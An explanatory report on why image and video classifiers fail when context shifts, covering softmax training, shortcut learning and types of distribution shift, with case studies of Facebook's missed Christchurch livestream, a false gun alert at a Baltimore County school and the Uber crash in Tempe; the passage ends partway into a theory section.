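# Why image and video classifiers fail when the context changes

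## What an image classifier learns, and what a shift in context is

An image classifier is a program that has learned, from examples labelled by people, to assign a picture to one of a set of categories. An online shop may use one to sort product photographs into coats, shirts and boots. Hospitals use classifiers to look for disease in scans. Social networks use video classifiers, which label clips instead of single pictures, to look for violent footage.

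A classifier often relies on an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. Much of the time this helps, since cows, for example, tend to stand on grass. But when the surroundings, the camera, the place or the purpose changes, the classifier can give a wrong label with high confidence, as when Facebook's systems confused shootings with car washes.

### How training works

*Softmax Regression*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, describes a small classifier that sorts pictures into cats, chickens and dogs. To a computer, a picture is a grid of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. The textbook's classifier computes three weighted sums of four pixels, one for each category. A practical network puts many layers of arithmetic between the pixels and the final sums. Each layer combines the numbers from the layer before it, and the later layers come to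 respond to visual features such as a patch of fur, the outline of a wing or a stretch of green. The network learns these features during training, without anyone specifying them in advance. Its last layer then computes a weighted sum of the features to give each category a score.

Scores can be of any size, and some are negative. A function called softmax turns them into positive numbers that sum to 1:

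$$\hat{y}_j = \frac{e^{o_j}}{\sum_k e^{o_k}}$$

Here $o_j$ is the score for category $j$. Suppose a picture scores 1.0 for cat, 2.2 for chicken and 0.3 for dog. The exponentials are 2.72, 9.03 and 1.35, and dividing each by their sum gives 0.21, 0.69 and 0.10, so the classifier labels the picture "chicken".

During training the program compares this output with the label that a person gave the picture. The usual penalty, the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of the number that softmax gave to the right category. If the picture does show a chicken, the penalty is 0.37; if it shows a dog, 2.30. Calculus then gives the direction in which to nudge every weight so that the penalty falls a little. For a real chicken the nudge raises the chicken score and lowers the other two, each in proportion to the share it wrongly took. Engineers repeat the step over the whole collection of pictures,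 usually many times, in search of the network $f$ with the smallest average penalty:

$$\hat{f} = \arg\min_f \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L\big(y_i, f(x_i)\big)$$

This is called empirical risk minimisation. The formula contains $N$ pictures $x_i$, their labels $y_i$ and a penalty $L$, and nothing in it marks which pixels belong to the chicken. *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (Ye, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) points out that the optimisation does not distinguish features essential to a category from those that merely occur alongside it. If straw on a barn floor lowers the average penalty, the classifier will learn to use straw, and there are theoretical reasons to expect that this will often happen. The formula also treats every label as correct, although *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) notes that people make labelling mistakes and that some pictures are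 ambiguous.

### What a held-out test measures

Engineers set aside a random part of the labelled pictures before training and measure the network's accuracy on it afterwards. A high score rules out pure memorisation, in which the network learns nothing that carries over to new pictures. But the held-out pictures come from the same source as the training pictures, so they share the same regularities.

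*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a made-up task of telling stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars are always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. A classifier could sort these pictures by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, because the moons are smaller. All three rules pass a held-out test, and more pictures from the same source would not show which rule the classifier had learned. The position rule would fail if the shapes were moved, and the pixel-count rule would fail if their sizes varied.

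In an old story that illustrates the same point, the US Army photographed a forest without tanks in the early morning and the same forest with tanks at noon, then trained a classifier on the pictures. The classifier seemed to detect tanks perfectly but had learned to distinguish trees with shadows from trees without them. Held-out pictures from the same two sessions would have shown the same shadows, so the test score would have been excellent. The illustration works whether or not the story is true. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* presents it as fact, while Geirhos and colleagues call it "the tank legend", which is probably the safer description.

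### Confidence scores and thresholds

The number that softmax gives to the chosen label, 0.69 for the chicken, is the classifier's confidence score. Systems that act on labels usually compare this score with a threshold and act when the score is higher. A moderation system might delete clips that score above 0.95 and send those between 0.60 and 0.95 to a person. A lower threshold catches more of what the operator is looking for but raises more false alarms, so the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. It also depends on calibration, which is how well confidence matches accuracy. If a classifier is well calibrated, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

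The way softmax computes confidence gives some reason for caution. It uses only the differences between scores, so weak evidence for every category can produce the same confidence as strong evidence for every category. Subtracting 10 from each score in the example gives −9.0, −7.8 and −9.7, and the chicken still receives 0.69. The outputs also have to sum to 1 over the categories on the list, so this classifier will divide its confidence among cat, chicken and dog even when shown a bicycle. Multiplying all the scores by four leaves the label unchanged but raises the confidence from 0.69 to 0.99. Cross-entropy encourages this kind of scaling because the penalty keeps falling as confidence in the right label rises, even after the classifier labels a training picture correctly.

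### Video classifiers and vision-language models

A video classifier takes in a sequence of frames, and its features can describe how the frames change as well as how each one looks. The scores, softmax and average penalty work as before. Motion provides extra information when the category is an action, such as swimming. The network can still learn to rely on the background, though, because a single frame of blue water may be enough to pick out most of the swimming clips in a collection.

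A vision-language model has learned from images together with text, and users can name the categories when they use it. *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Choi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways in which such models classify. OpenAI's CLIP turns the image into a list of numbers and each candidate label, written as text, into another. It then picks the label whose list is most similar to the image's and derives its confidence scores from the similarities. Models such as LLaVA-1.5 and GPT-4o receive the image along with a written question and answer it in words. With either kind, it is harder to say what lies outside the training data, because nobody drew up a fixed list of categories beforehand. The text can also include context, as in the caption "cows in a meadow", which links the meadow to the cows.

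### Distribution shift in symbols

Write $x$ for an image and $y$ for its label. The training distribution, $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$, is the population of images and labels from which the training examples came; it says how often each pairing of image and label occurs. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, define a shift as any case in which $P_{\text{train}}(x,y)$ differs from the distribution that the classifier meets in use. One can split the joint distribution in two ways:

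$$P(x,y) = P(x)\,P(y \mid x) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$$

The first product combines how common each image is with which label is right for it. The second combines how common each category is with what its members look like. Each standard type of shift changes one factor and keeps the other fixed.

In **covariate shift**, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes, but the right label for any given input does not, so $P(y \mid x)$ stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model trained on daytime images and used at night. Another example is a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then used on cartoons of them. Covariate shift would not harm a network that had learned $P(y \mid x)$ exactly for every possible image, but real networks only approximate it, and only for the kinds of images in their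 training data.

In **prior shift**, $P(y)$ changes while $P(x \mid y)$ stays the same. Suppose a photo-sorting program was trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs and is now used at a kennel where dogs outnumber cats nine to one. The animals look the same as before. But suppose a certain blurry, furry shape is twice as common among cat pictures as among dog pictures. In training, the odds were 2 to 1 that it was a cat. At the kennel they are 2 to 9, so the probability of "cat" drops from 67% to 18%, and the better guess is now "dog". This is why *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) lists $P(y \mid x)$ among the quantities that change under prior shift. Sharp pictures are barely affected, because it is almost always clear which animal they show.

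In **concept shift**, the right label for the same input changes, so $P(y \mid x)$ changes while $P(x)$ may stay the same. A photograph of a pair of jeans can deserve the label "fashionable" one year and not ten years later. *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) gives a medical example, a patchy pattern on chest X-rays that doctors might once have labelled bacterial pneumonia and, after 2020, COVID-19 pneumonia. The pandemic also made COVID-19 pneumonia far more common, which is prior shift, so this example involves both kinds of shift. Concept shift can be impossible to detect from the images alone. If everyone swapped the names "cat" and "dog", the incoming pictures would look the same as before.

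Researchers do not always use these terms the same way. Moreno-Torres and colleagues found a paper that gave two non-equivalent definitions of covariate shift. They use that term only where the input determines the label, and "prior shift" only where the label gives rise to the input. Photographs fit both descriptions, since a cow causes the picture of a cow, and an annotator then looks at the picture and labels it. Prior shift is also called "label shift" and "prevalence shift", but Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use "label shift" to include the appearance of entirely new categories.

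In real cases, both factors can change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues set such shifts aside as rarer than the others and too hard to solve. It seems doubtful that they are rarer for pictures. Jeon and colleagues give the example of automatic wildlife cameras, where classifiers are used at new camera sites with new backgrounds, and the number of pictures per species is also uneven.

### Context, cues and shortcuts

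The context of an object is everything else in the image or clip, including the background, other objects, viewpoint, lighting and camera. A core cue is a visual feature of the thing to be named, such as the shape of a cow's head. A context cue is a feature of the surroundings that correlates with a label in the training data, such as the grass in photos labeled "cow". Which cues are core depends on the task. If the classifier names landscapes, the grass is core and the cow is context.

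In *Identifying and Benchmarking Natural Out-of-Context Prediction Problems*, Madras and Zemel (2021) define context cues in a way that can be computed. They consider a cue good if it occurs often with the object and is easier to detect than the object, since otherwise a network might as well detect the object directly. They use size as a proxy for ease of detection. For each candidate cue $C$ and object $Y$, they average the area of $C$ minus the area of $Y$ over the pictures that contain $Y$, and count $C$ as a context cue for $Y$ if the result exceeds a cut-off. Road qualifies as a cue for cars, dining table for bowls, and grass for cows. They then use these cues to select two kinds of difficult picture. A "hard positive" contains the object without its usual cues, like the inside of an aeroplane with no sky in view. A "hard negative" contains the cues without the object, like a dining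 table covered in plates but no bowls.

Where does a change of context sit among the types of shift? A cow on a beach is still a cow, so $P(y \mid x)$ has not moved, and the change is a covariate shift. But consider a network that has come to rely on grass. Write $c$ for "there is grass in the picture". The probability of a cow given grass is an average over all the pictures with grass in them:

$$P(y \mid c) = \sum_x P(y \mid x)\,P(x \mid c)$$

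If photographs of golf courses replace the farm photographs, the first factor in the sum stays the same but the second changes, and grass becomes associated with golfers. A shift can therefore change which label a context cue is associated with, even when the correct label of every image stays the same.

A shortcut is a decision rule that works on the training distribution but relies on cues that fail when the context shifts. Whether a rule is a shortcut depends on the shift. A classifier that recognizes cows by the grass around them may work for years on a farm where the cows never leave the pasture. Geirhos and colleagues contrast shortcuts with the "intended solution", and concede that which solution is intended lies "in the eye of the beholder".

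### Out of context and out of distribution

An out-of-context image shows a familiar object in surroundings that were rare or absent for it in training, like the cow on the beach. An out-of-distribution input is unlike anything in the training distribution, such as an object from a category missing from the training set. A good classifier should still label the cow correctly, but the cat-chicken-dog classifier has no correct label for a bicycle, so its best response would be to decline to give one.

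Researchers disagree about which images count as out-of-distribution. Madras and Zemel reserve the term for inputs from another domain and place out-of-context examples inside the training distribution, in its thinly populated regions. They add that researchers also disagree about "context" itself, with some studying surroundings that never occurred in training and others studying surroundings that are merely odd for the object. Yang and colleagues take the mainstream meaning of out-of-distribution to be a new category. In their view, a classifier should normally cope with new scenery, though in high-risk work such as medical imaging it may be right to reject anything unfamiliar. Geirhos and colleagues apply the term to any test data that differ systematically from the training data, so the cow on the beach is out-of-distribution by their definition, though ordinarily not by Yang and colleagues'.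 *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) suggests calling a set of images out-of-distribution if a classifier's accuracy on it falls below a level the user has fixed. This removes some of the ambiguity but makes the answer depend on the classifier.

Even rare surroundings vary in how rare they are. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) cut objects out of photographs, fill in the holes, and paste in other objects, ranked by how distant their categories are from the original object's category.

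### Which evidence answers which question

Experimenters can use composite pictures to test whether the background alone changes the label, because they can keep the object and swap what lies behind it, although the pasting may leave traces in the picture. Comparable experiments on video separate the action from the scene. Reports of failures in use isolate causes less cleanly and seldom give an error rate, but they do establish that a failure happened outside the laboratory and what followed from it. Theory can address why training would produce such failures, but its answers hold only under its assumptions.

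Someone about to install a classifier in a new hospital will care more about how much accuracy it could lose there. Tests on real images from new places and cameras measure that loss, with many things changing at once. Measurements of confidence show whether a confidence threshold would have caught the errors. In war, an opponent may deliberately change how things look, so it is unclear how far findings from ordinary photographs apply. Trials of remedies compare a new method with plain empirical risk minimisation. They often report worst-group accuracy, which is accuracy on the subgroup of images where the classifier does worst, such as water birds photographed on land.

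## Reported failures in use: violent video, school cameras and a road crash

### The Christchurch livestream

On 15 March 2019 a white supremacist attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and killed 51 people. He streamed close to 20 minutes of the attack on Facebook Live from a helmet camera. Facebook had a classifier that scored videos for graphic violence, but this video did not score high enough to set off an alarm. Guy Rosen, a Facebook vice president, wrote in *A Further Update on New Zealand Terrorist Attack* that the company removed the video within minutes of hearing from the New Zealand police. Good Morning America reported that it had drawn about 4,000 views by then. Over the next day Facebook blocked at least 1.2 million copies at upload and took down about 300,000 more that had got through.

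Much of what the public knows about Facebook's failure to detect the Christchurch attack video comes from a 22-page internal document of June 2019, which Frances Haugen, a former employee, later disclosed to US regulators. According to Gizmodo's *How the 2019 Christchurch Massacre Changed Facebook Forever*, Facebook's staff wrote in the document that they "did not proactively detect this video as potentially violating" and that the video's violence score was relatively low. No user reported the video until it had been on the platform for 29 minutes.

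Neil Potts, Facebook's public policy director, blamed the position of the camera for the low violence score given to footage of a mass murder. He told British lawmakers that Facebook had not previously come across terror footage filmed from the attacker's own viewpoint, according to Fortune's *Facebook Executive Testifies on AI Failure* (2019). Potts also called it a "first-person shooter video". That phrase usually means a kind of video game in which the player looks out over a gun, but at Facebook it could also mean a real attack filmed by the attacker, which matters when reading later accounts of the company's errors.

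Rosen gave two reasons. The first was that classifiers need thousands of examples to learn from, and attacks like this one are rare. The company had plenty of graphic violence to train on, and Rosen said the approach had worked very well for that content, but probably little of the footage looked like this attack. The second was the difficulty of telling such an attack from "visually similar, innocuous content" such as livestreamed video games.

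These explanations describe different faults. If the problem was rarity, the classifier had learned nothing useful about violence filmed from the shooter's viewpoint. If the problem was resemblance, it had learned that a gun at the bottom of a moving frame usually meant a game, so it wrongly treated the viewpoint as evidence that the video was harmless. Both would be covariate shift, because the viewpoint changed but the right label for a killing does not depend on it. Facebook did not publish a test that would distinguish the two explanations. The section on video covers later experiments on first-person viewpoint.

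Facebook had few livestreamed shootings to train its systems on, so to fix the problem it gathered substitutes: police and body-camera footage, "recreational shootings and simulations", and military videos that it obtained through partnerships with law enforcement. It built a detector that staff called "First Person Shooter (FPS)" and improved an existing tool. Before the attack, Gizmodo reported, Facebook's systems could detect a violation only after five minutes of broadcast. Afterwards they could flag a livestreamed shooting in about 12 seconds.

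That is a large gain when the attacker starts filming as the violence starts. But 12 seconds is the delay only for shootings that the detector recognises. It doesn't measure how many shootings the detector misses or how many harmless videos it flags. Gizmodo listed some later misses: the shooting of David Dorn, a retired police chief, in 2020, and a man who streamed the shooting of his girlfriend a few months after that. In August 2021 a man making a bomb threat stayed live for hours. The bomb threat is perhaps an unfair test of a shooting detector because it is a different category. The two shootings are fairer tests, but without the footage it is impossible to tell whether they differed from the new training data in viewpoint, camera or some other way.

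### Cockfights, car crashes and a car wash

In October 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on further documents from Haugen. The article's opening, reprinted in Fox Business' *Facebook says AI will clean up the platform*, said that Facebook's AI could not consistently identify "first-person shooting videos". The problem remained two and a half years after Christchurch, even with the new detector in place. According to the same opening, the system also confused cockfighting with car crashes, which puzzled the company's researchers for weeks. "These are clearly cockfighting videos," an employee wrote, as quoted in Ars Technica's *Facebook AI moderator confused videos of mass shootings and car washes* (2021).

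The car-wash error is the best known of the set, but accounts of it conflict. Ars Technica reported that Facebook's tools labelled mass shooters' livestreamed videos as paintball games or a trip through a car wash. Techdirt's *Facebook AI Moderation Continues To Suck Because Moderation At Scale Is Impossible* repeats this version. The American Genius, an online news site, reported the reverse, that the AI mistook a car-wash video for a first-person shooting, while livestreamed shootings went unflagged. Ars Technica and The American Genius were both summarising the Journal, and the paragraphs that Fox Business reprinted do not mention a car wash.

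The direction of the error matters because one error leaves a video of a murder online and the other removes a harmless car-wash video. Ars Technica's version seems more likely to be right because it is more specific, giving two harmless labels instead of one, and it fits the Journal's statement that the system had trouble identifying shootings. The reversed version could easily have come from a hurried reading of "first-person shooter". But a classifier that can't reliably distinguish two kinds of video will often err in both directions, so both accounts could be true.

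Explanations of the car-wash error are conjecture. Footage from a head-mounted camera in a dim building may resemble footage shot through a windscreen in a dark tunnel, since both cameras move steadily forward past close objects, with sudden bursts of light or noise. Or the attacker may have filmed part of the video from inside a car. The paintball error is easier to understand because players carry guns and sometimes wear cameras on their heads, so the classifier may have confused the game with a real attack even if the backgrounds were different. Abrupt collisions and blurred motion might explain the errors with cockfights and car crashes, but Facebook's researchers had the videos and the classifier and were still puzzled for weeks, so an outsider's guess should not carry much weight.

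### What Facebook's percentages measure

Reports of these errors usually also cited very low removal rates. In March 2021 a team at Facebook estimated that the company's automated systems were removing content that accounted for 3% to 5% of views of hate speech, and 0.6% of views of content that broke its rules on violence and incitement. In 2019 a senior engineer had put the hate-speech figure at 2%, and thought it would be very difficult to get beyond 10% to 20% in the short to medium term without a major change of strategy.

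The method behind the estimates was sound in outline. As Ars Technica described it, employees ran the moderation tools on a sample of posts, had human moderators check the results, and then extrapolated the fraction to the whole platform. This catches errors that nobody complained about, which anecdotes cannot do. Missed posts also affected how the company's other rules worked. One data scientist pointed out that if Facebook misses 95% of hate speech, a group that should be penalised after five violations might commit 100 before five were detected.

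But hate speech and incitement include a great deal of written text, so the percentages are not error rates for a video classifier. In Afghanistan, where Facebook estimated that it caught 0.23% of hate speech, the company blamed the lack of a dictionary of slurs in local languages. The estimates also count only removals. According to the Journal's account, carried by Fox Business, when the algorithms were not certain enough to delete a post, Facebook showed it to fewer people and left the account unpunished. Such a post counts as a miss in the 3% to 5% estimate, even though the classifier had partly recognised it.

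The company's deletion threshold therefore affects the figures a good deal. Insiders told the Journal that Facebook's leaders worried more about taking down too many posts than too few, and that engineers trained their models to avoid false alarms as a result. But in a Facebook survey covering several parts of the world, users ranked mistaken removals as the least of their concerns, though more people in the United States saw them as a problem.

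Facebook disputed the overall impression the estimates gave but, as far as the reports show, not the estimates themselves. Its spokesman Andy Stone told the Journal that the removal figures left out other measures, such as reducing the reach of suspect posts. The company preferred to be judged on prevalence, the share of all views that go to hate speech. *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (Rosen, 2021) put that share at about 0.05%, or five views in every 10,000, and said it had fallen by almost half in three quarters. Engadget reported that Rosen also said the company had to be "confident" before removing anything. Rosen responded "This is not true" to the charge that Facebook's technology was inadequate and that it misrepresented its progress, according to Gizmodo Australia.

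Facebook also said publicly that its AI found 98% of hate speech before any user reported it. That figure and the 3% to 5% can both be correct. Suppose 1,000 hateful posts get equal numbers of views. The software finds and removes 49 of them, and users report one that it missed. The software has then found 98% of the 50 posts that Facebook dealt with, but 4.9% of the 1,000. The 98% can also rise without any improvement in the classifier, because the software's share grows when users report fewer posts. Two years before the Journal's article, Facebook had made it harder for users to file reports.

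Prevalence is a better measure of what users see, but it depends on everything that affects views, including the classifier's performance, how much hate speech people post and how widely the ranking system spreads it. If automated removals eliminated only a twentieth of hate-speech views, they can hardly have halved prevalence by themselves, so reduced distribution may well have contributed more, as Rosen argued. These figures don't show how often the video classifier mistook a shooting for something else, and neither side's account includes that number.

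### The crisp packet at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, 16, was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, while he and three other teenagers waited for a lift home from football practice. The school's security cameras fed a gun detector made by Omnilert. The detector, a classifier that also marks where an object is in the picture, marked a gun in Allen's hand. In an interview for WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen described "like eight cop cars" arriving and officers pointing guns. They made him kneel and handcuffed him.

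The software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, according to a lawsuit described in *What is Omnilalert?* (Matthews, 2026), so this was not a marginal case. It is less clear why the software scored it so high. Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education concluded, in a report quoted by The Baltimore Banner, that the crisp packet alone had not triggered the alert. The investigators pointed to the movement of Allen's hand, including its position and angle. He was holding something near his hip or pocket that stuck out a little past his fingers and was tilted slightly.

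An Omnilert spokesperson emphasized different causes, saying that the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image had made the bag look like a gun. Matthews's summary of the inspector general's finding includes the hand and the object's position as well as its reflective properties. When police showed Allen the image, he did not think it looked like a gun.

If the inspector general is right, this was an error of context. A hand held at the hip with something sticking out of it often appears with a gun but is not itself a gun, and a detector trained on pictures of people holding weapons could plausibly have learned to rely on that pose. If the vendor is right, the lighting gave the bag some of the visual features of a gun, and the pose may have mattered little. Running the footage through the detector again with the bag edited out, or filming the same bag in a hand held at chest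 height, could help show which explanation is correct. The press accounts of the investigation do not mention any such test, so the finding about the hand is best treated as an informed interpretation of the image.

Allen is Black, and his grandfather, Lamont Davis, suspected that race had played a part. The inspector general found that Omnilert "did not show any bias" because the software does not consider a person's race or gender and analyzes only a moving object. But software that does not consider race can still make more mistakes about some groups than others, for example if dark objects are harder to make out against dark skin in poor light. Finding out whether Omnilert does this would require counting the false alarms for each group of students and comparing those counts with how often the cameras recorded each group. Davis also asked whether the principal would have called for help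 had the boys been white.

### How a cancelled alert brought the police

The detector's mistake alone did not send anyone to the school. Omnilert's monitoring staff review its software's flags and forward those that seem serious to the district, as they did with this one at 7:04 p.m. Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) explains that the district's own safety staff then either validate the alert and call the police, or cancel it. Two district safety managers and a police representative looked at the images and cancelled the alert by 7:06. Up to this point the system had worked as intended, with people correcting the classifier's error in about two minutes.

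The school's principal had also received the alert, for information only. At 7:17 the principal reported it to the school's resource officer, a police officer attached to the school. It was after school hours, so the officer called the local precinct. The first police car arrived at 7:23, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. According to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, the principal had sent on a screenshot from the original alert without checking that the alert was still active.

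The principal reported seeing the cancellation only after trying to reach safety staff and speaking to police who had already cleared the grounds. The design of the notifications probably contributed to the delay. The principal had opened the alert from a text message, played the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Doing this on a phone "could cause the user to overlook the cancellation text message", the inspector general wrote. Fifteen people had received the alert, ten of them from the police department. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people get alerts and that staff use Omnilert's app, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. Investigators had heard that administrators received in-person training before the system went live, but could not confirm it because nobody produced attendance records.

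Either a better classifier or a cancellation message that stayed on the screen would have spared the students. Omnilert maintained that its system had operated as designed, because it detected a possible threat and forwarded it for human review. That is a fair description of what happened before 7:06. But the design relied on people to catch errors, and two sets of reviewers had to deal with a false alarm before the principal picked up the phone.

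### Why the false-alarm figures are not an error rate

Four students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. In their complaint, they accuse school officials of having "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols" against false alerts, according to *Students sue Baltimore County schools* (Griffith, 2026). The students want damages and a court order stopping the schools from using such detectors until the county has proper procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. They also allege, citing the inspector general, that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County schools were false positives.

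According to the inspector general's figures, Omnilert's monitors filtered out 96% of the objects that the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required notifying the police. At these rates, the monitors would forward 400 of every 10,000 flagged objects, and fewer than four of those would require notifying the police.

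An alert that needs no police response is not always a mistake about the object, so these figures do not support an error rate above 99.9%. Some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. A detector that marks a realistic toy pistol has arguably worked as intended, even though staff who recognise the toy will rightly not call the police.

The choice of denominator makes an even bigger difference. The percentages describe flags, but the cameras produce video all day. The district had connected more than 7,000 cameras (the inspector general counted 9,500), and staff had received thousands of alerts since 2023. Even 7,000 forwarded alerts would average about one per camera over the whole period. False alarms may be extremely rare as a share of all the times a student walked past a camera with a phone, an umbrella or a bag of crisps. But guns in schools are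 rarer still, so nearly all alarms will be false even with a good detector. The section on uncertainty works through the arithmetic.

These figures make the 90% score look unreliable. If the software's confidence were well calibrated, nine out of ten alerts with that score should show a gun. That is hard to reconcile with police responding to fewer than one in a hundred forwarded alerts, unless most alerts scored far lower than the one at Kenwood or a great many showed replicas. A table of scores and outcomes would show whether the confidence scores are well calibrated, and Omnilert's records may well contain the necessary data.

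The figures do not include the number of guns that the software failed to flag. Omnilert is being sued over one such alleged failure. In January 2025 a 17-year-old opened fire at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, killing a 16-year-old student, Josselin Corea Escalante, and then himself. In May 2026 a student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company responsible for installing and maintaining the system. The complaint alleges that the detector was running and did not identify the handgun before the first shots. It also alleges that Omnilert did not adequately disclose how camera placement, lighting, distance and the visibility of the weapon limit its product. No court has ruled on these claims.

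Camera placement and lighting count as context in this report, and both can differ between schools. But if the gun was never clearly in view, no classifier could have found it, and the failure was in the camera placement. The two lawsuits also concern opposite errors, and moving the detection threshold to prevent one makes the other more likely. Reducing both would require a detector that distinguishes guns from other objects more reliably.

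### The Uber test car in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at a point with no crossing. The crash is by far the best documented of the cases here because the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) obtained the car's data and reconstructed the last seconds. It also involved the system least like an ordinary image classifier. The car, a modified Volvo, carried eleven cameras, eight radars and a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its software combined data from all three kinds of sensor to label objects as vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists or "other".

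NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) lists the labels that the software gave the woman, with the path it predicted for her:

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 | other (from lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the lane to the left of the car |
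| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches several times between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, directly ahead |

The software never labeled the woman a pedestrian. The sensors detected her in good time, when she was about 350 feet away, and the software tracked an object at her position until the impact. But its classification of her kept changing, and its predictions depended on that classification.

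The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and a goal based on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane was normally given the goal of continuing along that lane. An object labelled "other" got no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object. When the new label was "other", it predicted that she would stay still. When the label stayed "bicycle" long enough for the software to build up a track, it predicted that she would continue along the lane next to the car's. The software did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the car hit her.

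A correct label might have helped less than one would expect, because the software assigned no explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crossing. It could still predict from their observed speed that they would walk across, but only if it labelled them as pedestrians continuously. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, an earlier document from the same investigation, states that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". The engineers had tied the expectation that people cross roads to the presence of a crosswalk, much as a network might tie cows to grass.

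The two NTSB documents differ on why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. The *Vehicle Automation Report* says it was because she was crossing where there was no crosswalk, which would mean that the surroundings had determined the label. The final report separates two failures: the system could detect and identify pedestrians in general but did not assign them jaywalking as a goal, and it failed to identify this one because identifying objects is a challenging task for any such system. The final report's account fits the description of the software better, since both documents describe the crosswalk rule as part of path prediction, which came after labelling. But calling identification "a challenging task" hardly explains the failure. The label may have kept changing because a person walking beside a bicycle has neither the outline of an ordinary pedestrian nor that of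 a rider, though the NTSB did not establish this.

Uber could have foreseen a pedestrian crossing that road, even if something about this woman was unusual for its software. Its cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Its operators reported that they sometimes met people crossing away from the crosswalks, and their training included jaywalkers. The central reservation also had a brick pattern that looked like a footpath, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk.

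As at Kenwood, the wrong label was only part of what went wrong. By the time the software detected an emergency, preventing the crash would have required harder braking than its limits allowed. Uber had programmed the car to wait one second before braking in an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After that second, the software would apply its maximum braking only if that could still prevent the collision. Maximum braking could not, so the car sounded an alert and began slowing gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. Volvo's simulations suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

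The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road. The operator was streaming a television show on a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The investigators found that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within 1.9 seconds of coming out of the bend. They listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks and its poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors.

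Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the label changes and can expect a pedestrian to cross anywhere. It also removed the one-second delay. When Uber replayed the sensor data from the crash through a newer version, the software labelled the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and would have braked in time. The result is encouraging, but the NTSB relied on Uber's own simulation, which tested the software only on the crash already under investigation. Because several parts of the software had changed together, the simulation also does not show which change made the difference.

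### From single cases to rates and causes

Case reports are best at showing what follows from an error. A benchmark score would not have revealed that people could still act on a false alarm after it was cancelled, or that a driving program discarded its record of a woman's path each time it reclassified her. These details are useful to anyone building or buying such systems. They also prevent the common mistake of blaming the classifier for all of the harm. The same wrong labels could have caused no harm if the driver in Tempe had been attentive and the principal at Kenwood had seen one more text message.

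Case reports are almost useless for estimating how often such errors occur. People hear about a failure when someone is hurt, sues or leaks a document. A video of a shooting that the classifier scored low and few people watched might never come to light, and newspapers don't report the times a camera correctly ignores a bag of crisps. The known cases are therefore an incomplete and unrepresentative record of failures. To estimate error rates, evaluators have to choose samples without regard to the classifier's output, as Facebook's employees did with posts. This is harder for gun detection because a random hour of school video will almost never contain a gun. An evaluator would need to stage trials with replica weapons to measure misses and use ordinary footage to count false alarms.

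Causes are also hard to establish because a real incident happens only once and differs from the training examples in many ways at the same time. At Christchurch, the viewpoint, the event itself and the fact that it was live were all unusual. The people best placed to investigate also often have a stake in the answer. A vendor may prefer to blame the light, and a company that missed an attack may prefer to stress how rare such attacks are. The NTSB had no such stake and had data for every fraction of a second, but it still could not determine what made the labels in Tempe change. Finding the cue responsible takes an experiment. For the car-wash error, this would mean running the classifier again on the original clips with the surroundings replaced, but Facebook has not released the clips.

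## Why training rewards reliance on context: the theory

### A worked example with two cues

Suppose a collection of photographs shows cows and camels in equal numbers, and a program extracts two cues from each photograph. The first is the animal's outline, which looks like either a cow's or a camel's. It matches the label in 85% of the photographs and is wrong in the rest because the animal is far off, half hidden or lying down. The second is the ground, either grass or sand, which matches the label 95% of the time because most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand. Assume also that the two cues are independent given the label, so a cow with a misleading outline is no more likely than any other cow to be standing on sand.

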